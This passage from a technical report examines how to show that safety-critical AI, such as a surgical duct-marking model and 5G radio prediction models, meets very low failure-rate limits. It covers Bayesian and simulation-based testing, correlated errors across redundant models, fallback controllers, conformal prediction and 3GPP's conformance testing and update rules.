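Bayesian inference can reduce the testing needed by using what the assessor already knows, such as how developers built the AI and how similar products performed. Ordinary Bayesian methods require a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate, which few assessors could justify. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few statements about these probabilities and assumes the least favourable distribution that fits them.

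Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, an engineering goal stricter than the required limit b. In the worst case, all of that confidence sits exactly at ε and all of the doubt sits just above b. After n independent trials without a failure, the confidence that the AI meets the limit is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

For a limit of 10⁻⁵ and a goal of 10⁻⁶, an assessor who starts 90% confident reaches 95% after about 83,000 trials, compared with 300,000 with no prior evidence. An assessor who starts 75% confident needs about 205,000 trials, and one who starts 50% confident needs 327,000, slightly more than with no prior evidence. However, Bayesian and classical confidence do not mean quite the same thing.

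The weak point is justifying the 90%. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the expected probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To reach 90% this way, a developer would need eight comparable earlier models, all known to meet 10⁻⁶. Showing that one of them met 10⁻⁶ could take three million trials.

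The number of trials needed also depends heavily on the choice of prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many trials would justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. With a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, 4,602 trials without a failure are enough. A conservative analysis that keeps only three probabilities from that prior requires 46,861. If one trial fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320.

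Even two supposedly neutral priors can lead to different testing requirements. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), on automated driving, notes that the widely used Jeffreys prior puts more weight near zero than a flat one. In a failure-free test against a limit of 10⁻⁵, switching from the flat prior to the Jeffreys prior reduces the requirement from about 300,000 trials to 192,000, with no more evidence about the AI. An assessor should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results and show how much the requirement depends on it.

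Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper shows that failure records also need to include the type of failure, because leaving it out can make a conservative calculation too optimistic. They modelled a vehicle monitor that can make two kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed dangers. An assessor who knows only the total number of failures can regain confidence after one failure by observing enough further successes. But if the assessor knows which kind occurred, and can justify a minimum only for the overall failure rate, conservative confidence falls to zero and no number of successes restores it. This happens because the assessor can't rule out that good monitors almost never make that kind of mistake, in which case seeing one strongly suggests a bad monitor. Confidence can recover if the assessor can justify a small minimum rate for each kind separately.

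Evidence from an old setting counts for much less in a new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives a numerical example in which 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in one setting replace only about 120 in another, even though the second has fewer adverse scenarios. The manufacturer of a surgical AI would need a separate calculation for a new hospital and should not expect old cases to count in full.

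### Combining robustness checks with the operational profile

The method from Dong and colleagues, most of them at the University of Liverpool, weights failure rates by how often each kind of input occurs, like the earlier formula for a hospital's mix of cases. Instead of broad conditions such as inflammation, it uses cells, which are small regions of possible inputs. It has four steps:

1. Measure the smallest distance between two examples with different correct labels, and divide the input space into cells smaller than that. Every input in a cell should then have the same correct label.
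2. Estimate from operational data how often real inputs fall in each cell.
3. Generate random inputs in each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply the two figures for each cell, add up the results and calculate the uncertainty.

In one demonstration, each input was a point in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The average failure rate across cells was 0.30%, but weighting each cell by how often inputs fell in it raised the rate to 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes where inputs were common. The upper confidence limit was only slightly higher and also rounded to 0.49%.

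That narrow margin covers only the uncertainty the method calculates. The estimate also depends on several assumptions, including that the data represent real use and that inputs are spread evenly within each cell. If a cell contains no labelled example, the method treats the model's majority answer as correct, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout the cell would appear to make no errors there.

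Images are harder still because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers and check only a sample of regions. On small colour photographs, each region took 6.74 seconds to check. Developers can use the method to find where failures matter most, but failure rates near 5 × 10⁻³ on simple data are far from evidence of 10⁻⁵ on surgical video.

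### Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator can produce rare cases on demand. Importance sampling simulates them more often than they occur in real use, then corrects for the difference. If p(x) is the probability of case x in real use and q(x) is its probability in the simulation, each failure in case x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. As *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) explains, the method needs far fewer simulations when q concentrates on the cases likely to fail. Engineers often find those cases with a surrogate, an approximate model that takes less computation than the full simulator.

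Suppose unusual anatomy occurs in 1 in 10,000 operations and the AI fails on 1 in 100 of those cases, contributing 10⁻⁶ to its failure rate. Ordinary random simulation would take about 100 million cases to produce 100 such failures. If half the simulated cases have unusual anatomy, 20,000 cases are enough. Each failure then counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, and the estimate is

100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000 = 10⁻⁶

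The method can estimate low failure rates when the problem is well specified. The algorithm in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) accurately estimated failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ in numerical examples.

Its main weakness for AI is that it requires knowing p(x). If the unusual anatomy really occurs in 1 in 1,000 operations, the estimate above is ten times too low, however many cases the simulator runs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that the required distribution is rarely available in realistic tests of autonomous systems.

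The weights can also become very large. If the simulation almost never generates a situation that is fairly common in real use, a single failure there could dominate the estimate, and a test that happens to miss that failure can make the system look safer than it is. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits the weights with a defensive mixture, which draws some cases from the original distribution. If 10% of cases come from that distribution, no weight can exceed 10, which makes it possible to calculate a valid confidence limit from a finite number of simulations.

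Other methods only search for failures. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of two such methods, adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based failure sampling, on a commercial autonomous trucking system. Both found rare failures where ordinary random simulation found none. The manufacturer can use these results to decide what to fix, but cannot calculate a failure rate from them unless each failure can be weighted by how often it would occur in real use. A random simulation that finds no failures is also weaker evidence than it may seem if a guided search of the same system then finds some.

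All of these methods estimate how often the AI fails in the simulator, so the earlier doubt about artificial surgical images applies to them too.

### Proving properties of small networks

Formal verification avoids sampling. An engineer writes a property as a mathematical statement, and a solver either proves that it holds for every input in a stated range or finds a counterexample. For example, if a small neural network sets a surgical instrument's speed from five measurements, a solver might prove that the network never commands more than 2 mm a second when the instrument is within 5 mm of a forbidden region. The network's violation rate within that range is then zero, so the assessor needs no trials to estimate it.

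Formal verification works best for small networks with a few numerical inputs, because the computation becomes impractical for large models and detailed images. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler warned that formal verification of computer systems in general is tractable only if engineers design the system for it. A manufacturer could follow that advice by giving a small, verifiable network final control over speed and leaving image recognition to a larger one.

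A harder obstacle for the duct marker is specifying what to prove, because no formula defines what a common bile duct looks like. A solver can try to prove that small changes to an image do not change the answer, but this does not help if the original answer is wrong. Littlewood and Strigini also warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. The speed network could satisfy its proof and still move too fast because a sensor reported the wrong distance.

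Probabilistic verification is a compromise that samples inputs and gives a statistical guarantee. *ProCerDCL* (2026) applies it to neural networks after a compiler has optimized them for particular hardware, a step that can introduce errors. Each verdict applies only to a specified distribution of inputs and method of judging the outputs. The tests used artificial variations, such as small random changes to an image or a patch placed on it, so a pass would not show how often the system would fail in real operations.

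### Which targets testing can support

The table applies these results to an AI that analyses live surgical video. It assumes three-hour operations, 95% confidence and no dangerous failures during the test. The verdicts are judgements about cost and current methods, and the boundaries between them would shift if evidence became cheaper to collect.

| Limit on dangerous failures per hour | Operations needed | What can support the claim |
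|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | Direct testing |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | Direct testing across many hospitals |
| 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 | Direct testing only in a very large programme; otherwise prior evidence, weighted simulation and measured safeguards as well |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | Mostly the other evidence, with direct testing as a check |
| 10⁻⁷ or lower | 10 million or more | Not currently demonstrable for a deep learning model on its own |

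Other components have different limits. A laboratory can directly test a radio to an error rate of 10⁻⁸ per block in a few days, and a solver may be able to prove a narrow property of a small neural network. The calculation for surgery also applies to automated vehicles, with miles driven instead of operations.

Measured safeguards can greatly reduce the testing needed in the middle rows. In the earlier duct marker example, the limit was 10⁻⁵ dangerous events an hour. Allowing for the instrument's distance from the duct and the surgeon's vigilance turned this into a limit of one wrong outline in 500 hours. Ruling out a higher rate takes 1,500 hours, or 500 operations, without a wrong outline, instead of 100,000 operations. The manufacturer then has to demonstrate both factors as well.

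If the evidence still falls short, Littlewood and Strigini see three options, which are to deploy the system with limited confidence, not to deploy it, or to accept a less strict requirement at first. They regard the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence should inform but cannot settle. A regulator could, for example, approve the duct marker for advice only at a few hospitals, and allow wider use as failure-free operations accumulate.

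## Lowering the failure rate with redundancy, error detection and fallback

Nobody can currently show that a deep learning model on its own has a dangerous failure rate as low as 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a system can fail less often than any of its parts. Radio engineers reach URLLC's targets partly by sending a message more than once. Factory engineers make unreliable links safe by checking every message and stopping the machine when the checks fail. Both methods can help with AI, but different AI models make many of the same errors, and a wrong answer can pass every check designed to detect damaged messages.

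### Two paths and a common cause

A radio can send copies of a message from antennas a few wavelengths apart, on different frequencies, at different times or through different base stations. Fading varies with all of these, so a deep fade that destroys one copy often leaves another intact.

The extra reliability uses up network capacity. Pocovi, Kolding and Pedersen (2022), in *On the Cost of Achieving Downlink Ultra-Reliable Low-Latency Communications in 5G Networks*, explain that an ordinary 5G link typically has an error rate of about 10% on the first attempt and resends what it loses. A URLLC link may be designed for 0.001%, which requires much more robust coding. It also sends data in slots of about 0.07 ms instead of 0.5 ms, so that a second attempt can still arrive within a millisecond. In their simulated city network, each megabit per second of URLLC traffic displaced up to 60 megabits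 per second of ordinary traffic.

Suppose each of two paths fails once in 1,000 messages. If the failures are independent, the chance that both paths fail is

0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶

Now suppose that 5% of each path's failures are common-cause failures, in which one event makes several supposedly separate components fail together. A metal trolley might block both antennas, for example. The chance that both paths fail is then

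0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁵

or about 5 in 100,000. The second path cuts the failure rate by a factor of 20 instead of 1,000, and further paths add almost nothing:

| Paths | All fail, if independent | All fail, with 5% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

To meet URLLC's limit of 10⁻⁵ with two such paths, an engineer would have to reduce the common-cause share to below about 0.9%. Mounting the antennas on opposite sides of the operating theatre would help more than adding a third beside the first two. Antennas that use the same operator share a core network even if they are far apart, so a faulty upgrade like the one at Optus could disable both.

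### Programs written separately

Engineers hoped for similar gains from duplicating software. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program from the same specification, and the system chooses an output by vote. AI has revived interest in the method by making extra versions cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Duplicate hardware can fail independently because parts wear out at different times, but software fails because of design mistakes rather than wear, and different programmers may make the same mistakes.

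In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that determines from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

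Six of the individual programs never failed, and the worst succeeded on more than 99% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and a version from California failed on every one of those cases, so it would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program.

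About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. For instance, more than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot to check for 180 degrees. The specification was clear on this point. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

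Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence would predict, not that it never works. A manufacturer also cannot easily show that its own versions are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates. Ruling out a joint failure rate above 10⁻⁹ an hour would take as much testing of the pair as of a single program with the same target.

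### How often AI models fail together

AI models have additional reasons to make the same mistakes, since developers often train them on the same data or start from the same pretrained model. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much this matters. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

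P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each err once in 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.05 between their errors gives about 5 joint errors in 100,000 cases, the same as for the two radio paths. A correlation of 0.25 gives about 25, so adding the second model reduces the error rate only fourfold. When errors are rare, the reduction factor can never be much greater than 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

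Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25 when 15 language models judged whether statements were true. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity and compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one type of classifier, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

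Outlining structures in medical images is the task closest to the duct marker's. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models that outline polyps, part of the heart, brain tumours and two structures at the back of the eye. The models used 11 different pretrained encoders, the part of a model that converts an image into numerical features. They counted an outline as a failure if its accuracy was in roughly the lowest third. By that measure, four models with different encoders were worth only 1.56 to 2.92 independent ones, depending on the task. Using the design effect formula again, with models in place of video frames, these figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 and 0.1 respectively. Dangerous errors are much rarer than outlines in the lowest third, so their correlation could be higher or lower.

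Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, ran a similar test on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. One detector got 19.4% of objects wrong. Adding a second model left 9.6% that both got wrong, whereas two detectors with the first one's error rate would share only about 4% if their errors were independent. With five models, 4.4% remained. Models with similar designs helped less, and using one model with five cameras left 9.7%, about the same as two different models with one camera.

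Those figures apply only if the system always picks the right answer when at least one model gives it, but a real system has to choose without an answer key. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 language models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Pairwise correlations can also underestimate how often all models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that all 67 language models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen cases are too few to estimate the ratio between the two rates precisely, but a common-cause model like the one for radio paths explains why such failures persist. If every model fails on the same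 fraction of cases, adding models cannot reduce the joint failure rate below that fraction.

More accurate models may not solve the problem of redundant models making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

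### A human as the second opinion

A surgeon who checks the duct marker may also make the same errors. For *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five types of neural network to diagnose skin conditions from close-up photographs. All five got the same image wrong significantly more often than chance would predict. Six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience then examined 190 difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with the reference diagnosis was 0.61 for the easy images and 0.08 for the difficult ones.

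The comparison somewhat overstates the contrast, because images that every network gets right are probably easier than average. Some of the shared errors also come from poor image quality, which a better camera could prevent. Even so, the experts did worst on the images where the networks most needed correction.

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes a similar overlap in breast screening and proposes that hospitals record clinicians' and AI's errors on the same cases. Such an audit would also suit a second AI model. The manufacturer could then claim only the reduction in joint errors that the audit demonstrates over enough cases.

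Comparing two models can reveal errors that only one of them makes, even if they share many others. Knight and Leveson describe dual programs in the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where the system disconnects if the programs keep disagreeing, and in Swedish railway signalling, where disagreement turns the signals red. Neither system has to work out which program is right, but both need a safe response to disagreement. That response is also triggered more often than a single program fails, because an error in either program can trigger it. For 37% of the objects in Nagao and Machida's driving test, at least one of five detectors was wrong.

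### Deliberate interference

A failure rate is an average over conditions that arise by chance, so it may not hold when an attacker chooses the conditions. Someone who jams a radio band can block every copy of a message sent over that band, and can do so at the worst moment of an operation. An attacker who can manipulate an AI's input can search for the rare inputs that the AI gets wrong. An AI that fails on one ordinary image in a million may fail on most of the images the attacker supplies, and an image that causes one model to fail may also cause its backup to fail.

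An ordinary checksum cannot reveal deliberate changes, because an attacker who alters a message can calculate a new checksum for it. Cryptographic authentication can reveal them because it depends on a secret key, but it cannot stop jamming. It also cannot detect that someone has altered the scene in front of a camera, since the camera then sends a genuine image of the altered scene.

IEC 61784-3, *Industrial communication networks* (2024), covers safety messages in factories and leaves security to a separate series, IEC 62443. An AI certificate should likewise state that its failure rate assumes no attack, and the manufacturer should provide a separate security assessment. Ordinary test cases don't show how often attacks will occur, which depends on who might attack and why.

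### The black channel principle

IEC 61784-3 also sets out how to send safety messages over a link that nobody has shown to be safe. IEC calls such a link a black channel. Engineers assume that any message may go wrong, and they put the protection in the devices at each end. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes standards for exchanging machine data, uses four checks in its version:

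| Check | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Message number | Loss, repetition, wrong order, inserted messages, impersonation |
| Time limit | Loss, repetition, delay |
| Sender's identity | Wrong address, impersonation |
| Checksum | Corruption, impersonation |

Impersonation here means an ordinary message that the receiver mistakes for a safety message because of a fault, rather than an attack.

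The checks work as follows:

1. The receiver sends a numbered request and starts a timer.
2. The sender returns the data with the number, its own identity and a checksum.
3. The receiver discards the message if any check fails. If errors are still rare, it repeats the request.
4. If errors become too frequent, the receiver gives the application fail-safe values, such as a stop command, instead of the sender's data.

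Because the receiver times the whole exchange, the two devices do not need synchronised clocks. Assessors also need to examine only the safety software at the ends, not the modems, base stations and switches in between. That software has to meet a strict limit. According to Walter (2025), in a lecture for Siemens, communication at SIL 3 must cause fewer than 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures an hour, which is a hundredth of the SIL 3 band's upper limit of 10⁻⁷.

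A factory robot can therefore be safe on a poor link, although it will stop often. URLLC makes those stops rarer, so it improves availability more than safety. The delay before a stop still matters. *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024) estimates the worst-case delay for a test system that includes a private 5G network. The industry association 5G-ACIA has endorsed a testbed for sending PROFIsafe, a widely used set of safety messages, over 5G.

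A wrong outline from the duct marker is a silent failure and would pass all four checks, because the black channel approach protects only the outline's delivery. The principle behind it could still apply more broadly. A designer can assume that the AI may produce any output and put the protection in a simpler component that engineers can verify.

### Takeover controllers and hard limits

One such component is a takeover controller, used in a simplex architecture. The AI moves the instrument while a monitor tracks its position and speed. The monitor hands control to the takeover controller before the instrument reaches a state that this controller could not make safe. The takeover controller may do little more than brake, so it is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. A radio can similarly return to a conventional algorithm when an AI feature performs badly.

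The monitor must act early enough for the instrument to stop. If the instrument moves at speed v, the handover takes time t, and the brakes slow it at a constant rate a, then

stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

An instrument moving at 20 mm/s travels 1 mm during a 50 ms handover and another 0.5 mm while braking to a stop at 400 mm/s². The monitor therefore has to intervene at least 1.5 mm from a forbidden region, plus an allowance for errors in measuring the position.

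If these calculations are right and the sensors work, the AI cannot drive the instrument into the region, however often the AI fails. But if the duct marker defines the region and mistakes one duct for another, the simple controller will protect the wrong tissue. A surgeon could mark the region by hand instead, but tissue moves during an operation.

The robot can also enforce hard limits on force, speed and reach, whatever the AI commands. A force limit reduces the risk of tearing tissue, but it would not stop the AI from clipping the wrong duct, which takes no more force than clipping the right one. Takeover controllers and hard limits are therefore most useful against dangers that a sensor can measure without the AI's help.

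### What conformal prediction guarantees

Protection against misread anatomy depends partly on the AI withholding doubtful answers, and we can't assume that a model will do so. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on difficult patient cases. All seven missed the same second fracture on one hip X-ray, and no system expressed uncertainty or declined to answer on any case it failed.

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when an answer is too doubtful. Suppose a model has to name the structure that the surgeon is about to clip, and the manufacturer will tolerate an error rate of α:

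1. The manufacturer collects n labelled cases that it did not use for training, known as calibration cases.
2. It gives each case a score, such as one minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct structure. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. With 999 cases and an α of 1%, this is the 990th score.
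4. For each new case, the system works out the score that every possible structure would have if it were the correct one, and lists those at or below the threshold.

If the list contains one structure, the screen shows its name. Otherwise, it shows "duct not identified". The method guarantees that

P(the list contains the correct structure) ≥ 1 − α

provided that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to the probabilities. Cases drawn at random from the same population satisfy this. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, which will simply produce longer lists and abstain more often.

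The guarantee is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for a particular kind of case. With an α of 1%, if patients with severe inflammation make up 2% of cases, the list could be wrong for half of them and right for every routine patient. The average also includes cases in which the system abstains. If the screen shows a structure's name in only 20% of cases and all the errors fall among them, 5% of the names the surgeon sees are wrong.

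The guarantee also fails if the new cases come from a different population, such as patients at another hospital or images from another camera. Video frames from one operation are not exchangeable with frames from another, so the manufacturer should treat each operation as one case, which leaves it with far fewer cases.

Conformal prediction also needs a large amount of data. For an α of 10⁻⁵, the manufacturer needs at least 99,999 calibration cases. With fewer, no score is high enough to serve as the threshold, so the list must include every structure and the system always abstains. A radio transmitter designed without assumptions about the shape of the fading needs about the same number of samples. With 99,999 cases, the guarantee holds only on average over repeated calibrations. To be 95% confident that a particular calibrated system meets the limit, the manufacturer needs about 300,000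 cases, as many as for a failure-free test.

### When stopping is not safe

A surgical robot may have no single fallback that is always safe, whereas railway signals can turn red and most factory robots can brake. If the robot freezes with a needle in tissue that moves as the patient breathes, the needle may tear the tissue. If it opens a clamp, a vessel may bleed, and if it withdraws while gripping something, it may injure the patient.

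A duct marker that only gives advice can abstain more easily, because the surgeon still has the camera image. A robot that places stitches by itself needs a separate fallback for each stage. For example, it might finish a stitch it has already started, then hold the tissue with very little force until a surgeon at the bedside takes over. Each fallback needs its own tests, including some with the network down.

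The manufacturer must also count the stops themselves as a source of danger:

injuries from stops per hour = stops per hour × probability that a stop causes injury

One stop in 1,000 hours with a 1% chance of injury gives 10⁻⁵ injuries an hour, the upper limit of SIL 1. Making the monitor more sensitive would catch more of the AI's errors, but if that raised the rate to one stop in 100 hours, the stops alone would cause 10⁻⁴ injuries an hour. The manufacturer therefore has to choose the sensitivity that minimises the total harm from missed errors and unnecessary stops. The link's reliability also affects safety here, because every interruption longer than the robot's survival time forces another stop.

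## Testing AI inside the radio and retesting it after updates

The wireless industry now has to test the AI in its own equipment. 5G-Advanced (3GPP's Releases 18 to 20) lets devices and base stations use trained models to predict which radio beam will be strongest, how the radio channel will change and where a device is. So 3GPP must decide what a model has to achieve in laboratory tests, and what should happen when a manufacturer replaces the model after the equipment is sold. Assessors of surgical AI must make the same two decisions with less data and more at stake.

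### Predicting the radio channel

A 5G base station sends the same data from many antennas at once and adjusts the signal at each one, so that the copies reinforce one another when they reach the phone. To choose this set of adjustments, called a precoder, it needs channel state information (CSI), a description of how the air is distorting the signal. The phone helps in three steps:

1. The base station transmits reference signals.
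2. The phone measures them, works out which precoder would suit the channel and reports it.
3. The base station uses that precoder until the next report.

A phone typically reports its channel state information (CSI) every 40 to 160 ms, according to *AI/ML Life-Cycle Management for Interoperable AI-Native RAN* (Huang, Fan Chiang and colleagues, 2025). A phone in a car at 100 km/h travels between 1 and 4.5 m in that time, so each report is soon out of date. In CSI prediction, a model in the phone uses recent measurements to predict which precoder will suit the channel a moment later, and the phone reports that precoder.

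Engineers score the prediction by its similarity to the best precoder:

similarity = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

Here w is the best precoder, w̃ is the predicted one, and w̃ᴴw is their inner product, which is largest when the two match. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. For a phone with a single antenna, a score of 0.9 means the phone receives 90% of the signal power that the best precoder would deliver. The connection slows down a little, and the usual checksums detect any damaged blocks so that they can be retransmitted.

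### What the laboratory measures

RAN4, the 3GPP working group that sets performance requirements for radios, drafted its approach to testing AI in 3GPP's *Proposed update for TR 38.843 with RAN4 part* (2025). One stated aim is that no device should "pass the test but perform poorly in the field". If a non-AI method already has a minimum requirement, RAN4 uses that method's performance as the baseline for the AI. Functions with no such predecessor get new requirements. RAN4 tests a trained model's outputs and may also test the commands that switch the model on and off, but it does not test how the manufacturer trained the model.

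By default, the test scenario is static. The channel model and the signal-to-noise ratio stay the same throughout, although the simulated signal still fluctuates. RAN4 adds a changing scenario only if a particular function needs one. Static tests are easier to repeat, but they don't show how the model performs when the type of channel changes, such as when a user walks out of a building. Nokia's *Robust conformance testing framework is a must for AI-native cellular systems* argues for changing the radio conditions during the test.

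For CSI prediction in Release 19, RAN4 settled on a ratio:

γ = data rate with the predicted precoder ÷ data rate with a random precoder

The agreed value of the ratio γ is 2.2, according to 3GPP's *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (2026), a record of a February meeting. Random choice is easy to beat, so this ratio alone does not show that the AI outperforms the older method. A year earlier, Apple had suggested to 3GPP that comparing values of γ could show how much the AI gains.

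Beam prediction is harder to test. The phone measures 8 beams to predict the best of 32, and the laboratory has to recreate them all in a test chamber. Nokia expects some tests to need up to 64 beams, whereas older tests needed only a few. According to a proposal submitted to 3GPP in August 2025, simulations of a whole city network are more realistic, but laboratories have calibrated only simpler channel models for their chambers. In February 2026, RAN4 had still not chosen the model. It had agreed to turn the phone between runs and pool the results, so good predictions in most orientations can make up for bad ones in another.

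Preventing models from passing the test and then performing poorly also conflicts with treating manufacturers fairly. The Chinese company CATT told 3GPP in April 2025 that a sufficiently detailed test description would help manufacturers generate training data that matches the test. A good model would then be less likely to fail because the test was unfamiliar, but a model that worked only under test conditions would be more likely to pass.

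### Generalisation tests

A model generalises if it keeps working under conditions that its training did not include. RAN4's generalisation tests are meant to show that a device reaches the minimum level in the named scenarios and does not get much worse in others. The laboratory keeps the device's configuration fixed and repeats the test in different environments. It could vary conditions such as the base station's antenna layout, the carrier frequency, the user's speed, and whether the user is indoors.

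The Release 19 tests for CSI prediction cover much less than that list. RAN4 had agreed on tests with one standard channel model, and in February 2026 it added two tests with another model. The added tests simulate a maximum frequency shift of 20 Hz, which at 3.5 GHz corresponds to a speed of about 6 km/h, so they don't cover a phone in a car at normal driving speed.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI/ML for Mobile Networks*, show how much a change of environment can matter. They trained five models to compress CSI to a quarter of its size and reconstruct it, then tested each one in other simulated environments. The table gives the reconstruction error, as a share of the channel's power, for the model that did best in the indoor room where it was trained.

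| Environment | Error without retraining | Error after fine-tuning there |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor room (original training) | 0.03% | – |
| City streets | 13% | 0.03% |
| Factory | 27% | 0.09% |
| Motorway | 11% | 0.01% |

Gao and colleagues found the losses particularly severe when a model moved between two simulators that represent radio waves in different ways, but the change of simulator cannot fully explain the losses. The room and the streets came from the same simulator, yet the error rose to 13%. The same design trained in the factory had an error of only 0.25% in the room, even though the two came from different simulators. An assessor therefore cannot infer from a successful move in one direction that the reverse move is safe.

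Fine-tuning restored nearly all the lost performance, but it took as much training as the original model, with a full dataset from the new environment and the same number of passes through the data. The result is in effect a new model, so the old model's test results do not apply to it.

### Supplying the other half of a split model

CSI compression raises a further problem, because one half of the model is in the phone and the other in the base station. An encoder in the phone squeezes the channel description into a short message, and a decoder in the base station reconstructs it. Different companies usually make the two halves. To test a phone, the laboratory needs a decoder, and a poor match could fail a good encoder. RAN4 has compared four sources for this test decoder:

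| Supplier of the test decoder | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's manufacturer | 3GPP has little to standardise | The manufacturer supplies half of its own test |
| A base station manufacturer | 3GPP has little to standardise | Companies must cooperate, and laboratories may need several decoders |
| 3GPP, which specifies it completely | Every phone meets the same decoder | 3GPP has the most work, and manufacturers can tune phones to a decoder that few networks may use |
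| The test equipment maker, following 3GPP's specification | Manufacturers know the decoder only in part | Results may differ between equipment makers |

RAN4 examined the last two options in trials. Companies generated data from the same simulation settings, but their datasets differed. When they trained encoders to work with another company's fixed decoder, similarity scores varied by as much as 30 to 50%, depending on whose data they used for training and testing. With a shared dataset mixed from five companies' data, the scores stayed within about 2% of the average. Equipment makers' own decoders also gave consistent results, within about 1.5%, if everyone used the mixed data. RAN4 concluded that this fourth option can work if 3GPP fully specifies the decoder's structure and everyone uses the same dataset.

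The trials show that written instructions may not be enough to make test data comparable. Two hospitals could follow the same rules for recording and labelling operations and still produce datasets on which the same duct marker scores differently. A shared dataset would make the results repeatable but would not make them representative of a third hospital.

### Updates after sale

A conventional radio algorithm may stay the same for a device's whole life, but manufacturers will want to retrain AI models as conditions change and better designs appear. RAN4 has considered three ways to check the new version. A draft submitted to 3GPP in October 2024 contains all three:

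- **Retest before rollout.** Someone validates the new model for the hardware it will run on before any device activates it. Nokia calls thorough testing of every update "an almost impossible task".
- **Monitor and fall back.** The network watches the model's performance in use. If it drops, the network switches to another model or returns to the non-AI method.
- **Store the first test's inputs.** The laboratory records what the original model received during its conformance test, along with the right answers if necessary, and later feeds the same data to the new model.

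By August 2025, RAN4 had given priority to monitoring, and the corresponding passage of its draft no longer mentioned stored inputs. 3GPP's *Topic Summary for [118][107] 6G AI* (2026) shows that the companies still disagreed about retesting when they turned to 6G. CATT and Qualcomm saw no need to retest a model that the manufacturer had only retuned. Samsung would allow such tests in the manufacturer's own laboratory, while ZTE wanted a separate testing laboratory to do them. Apple proposed a shadow mode, in which the new model runs alongside the old one without controlling anything.

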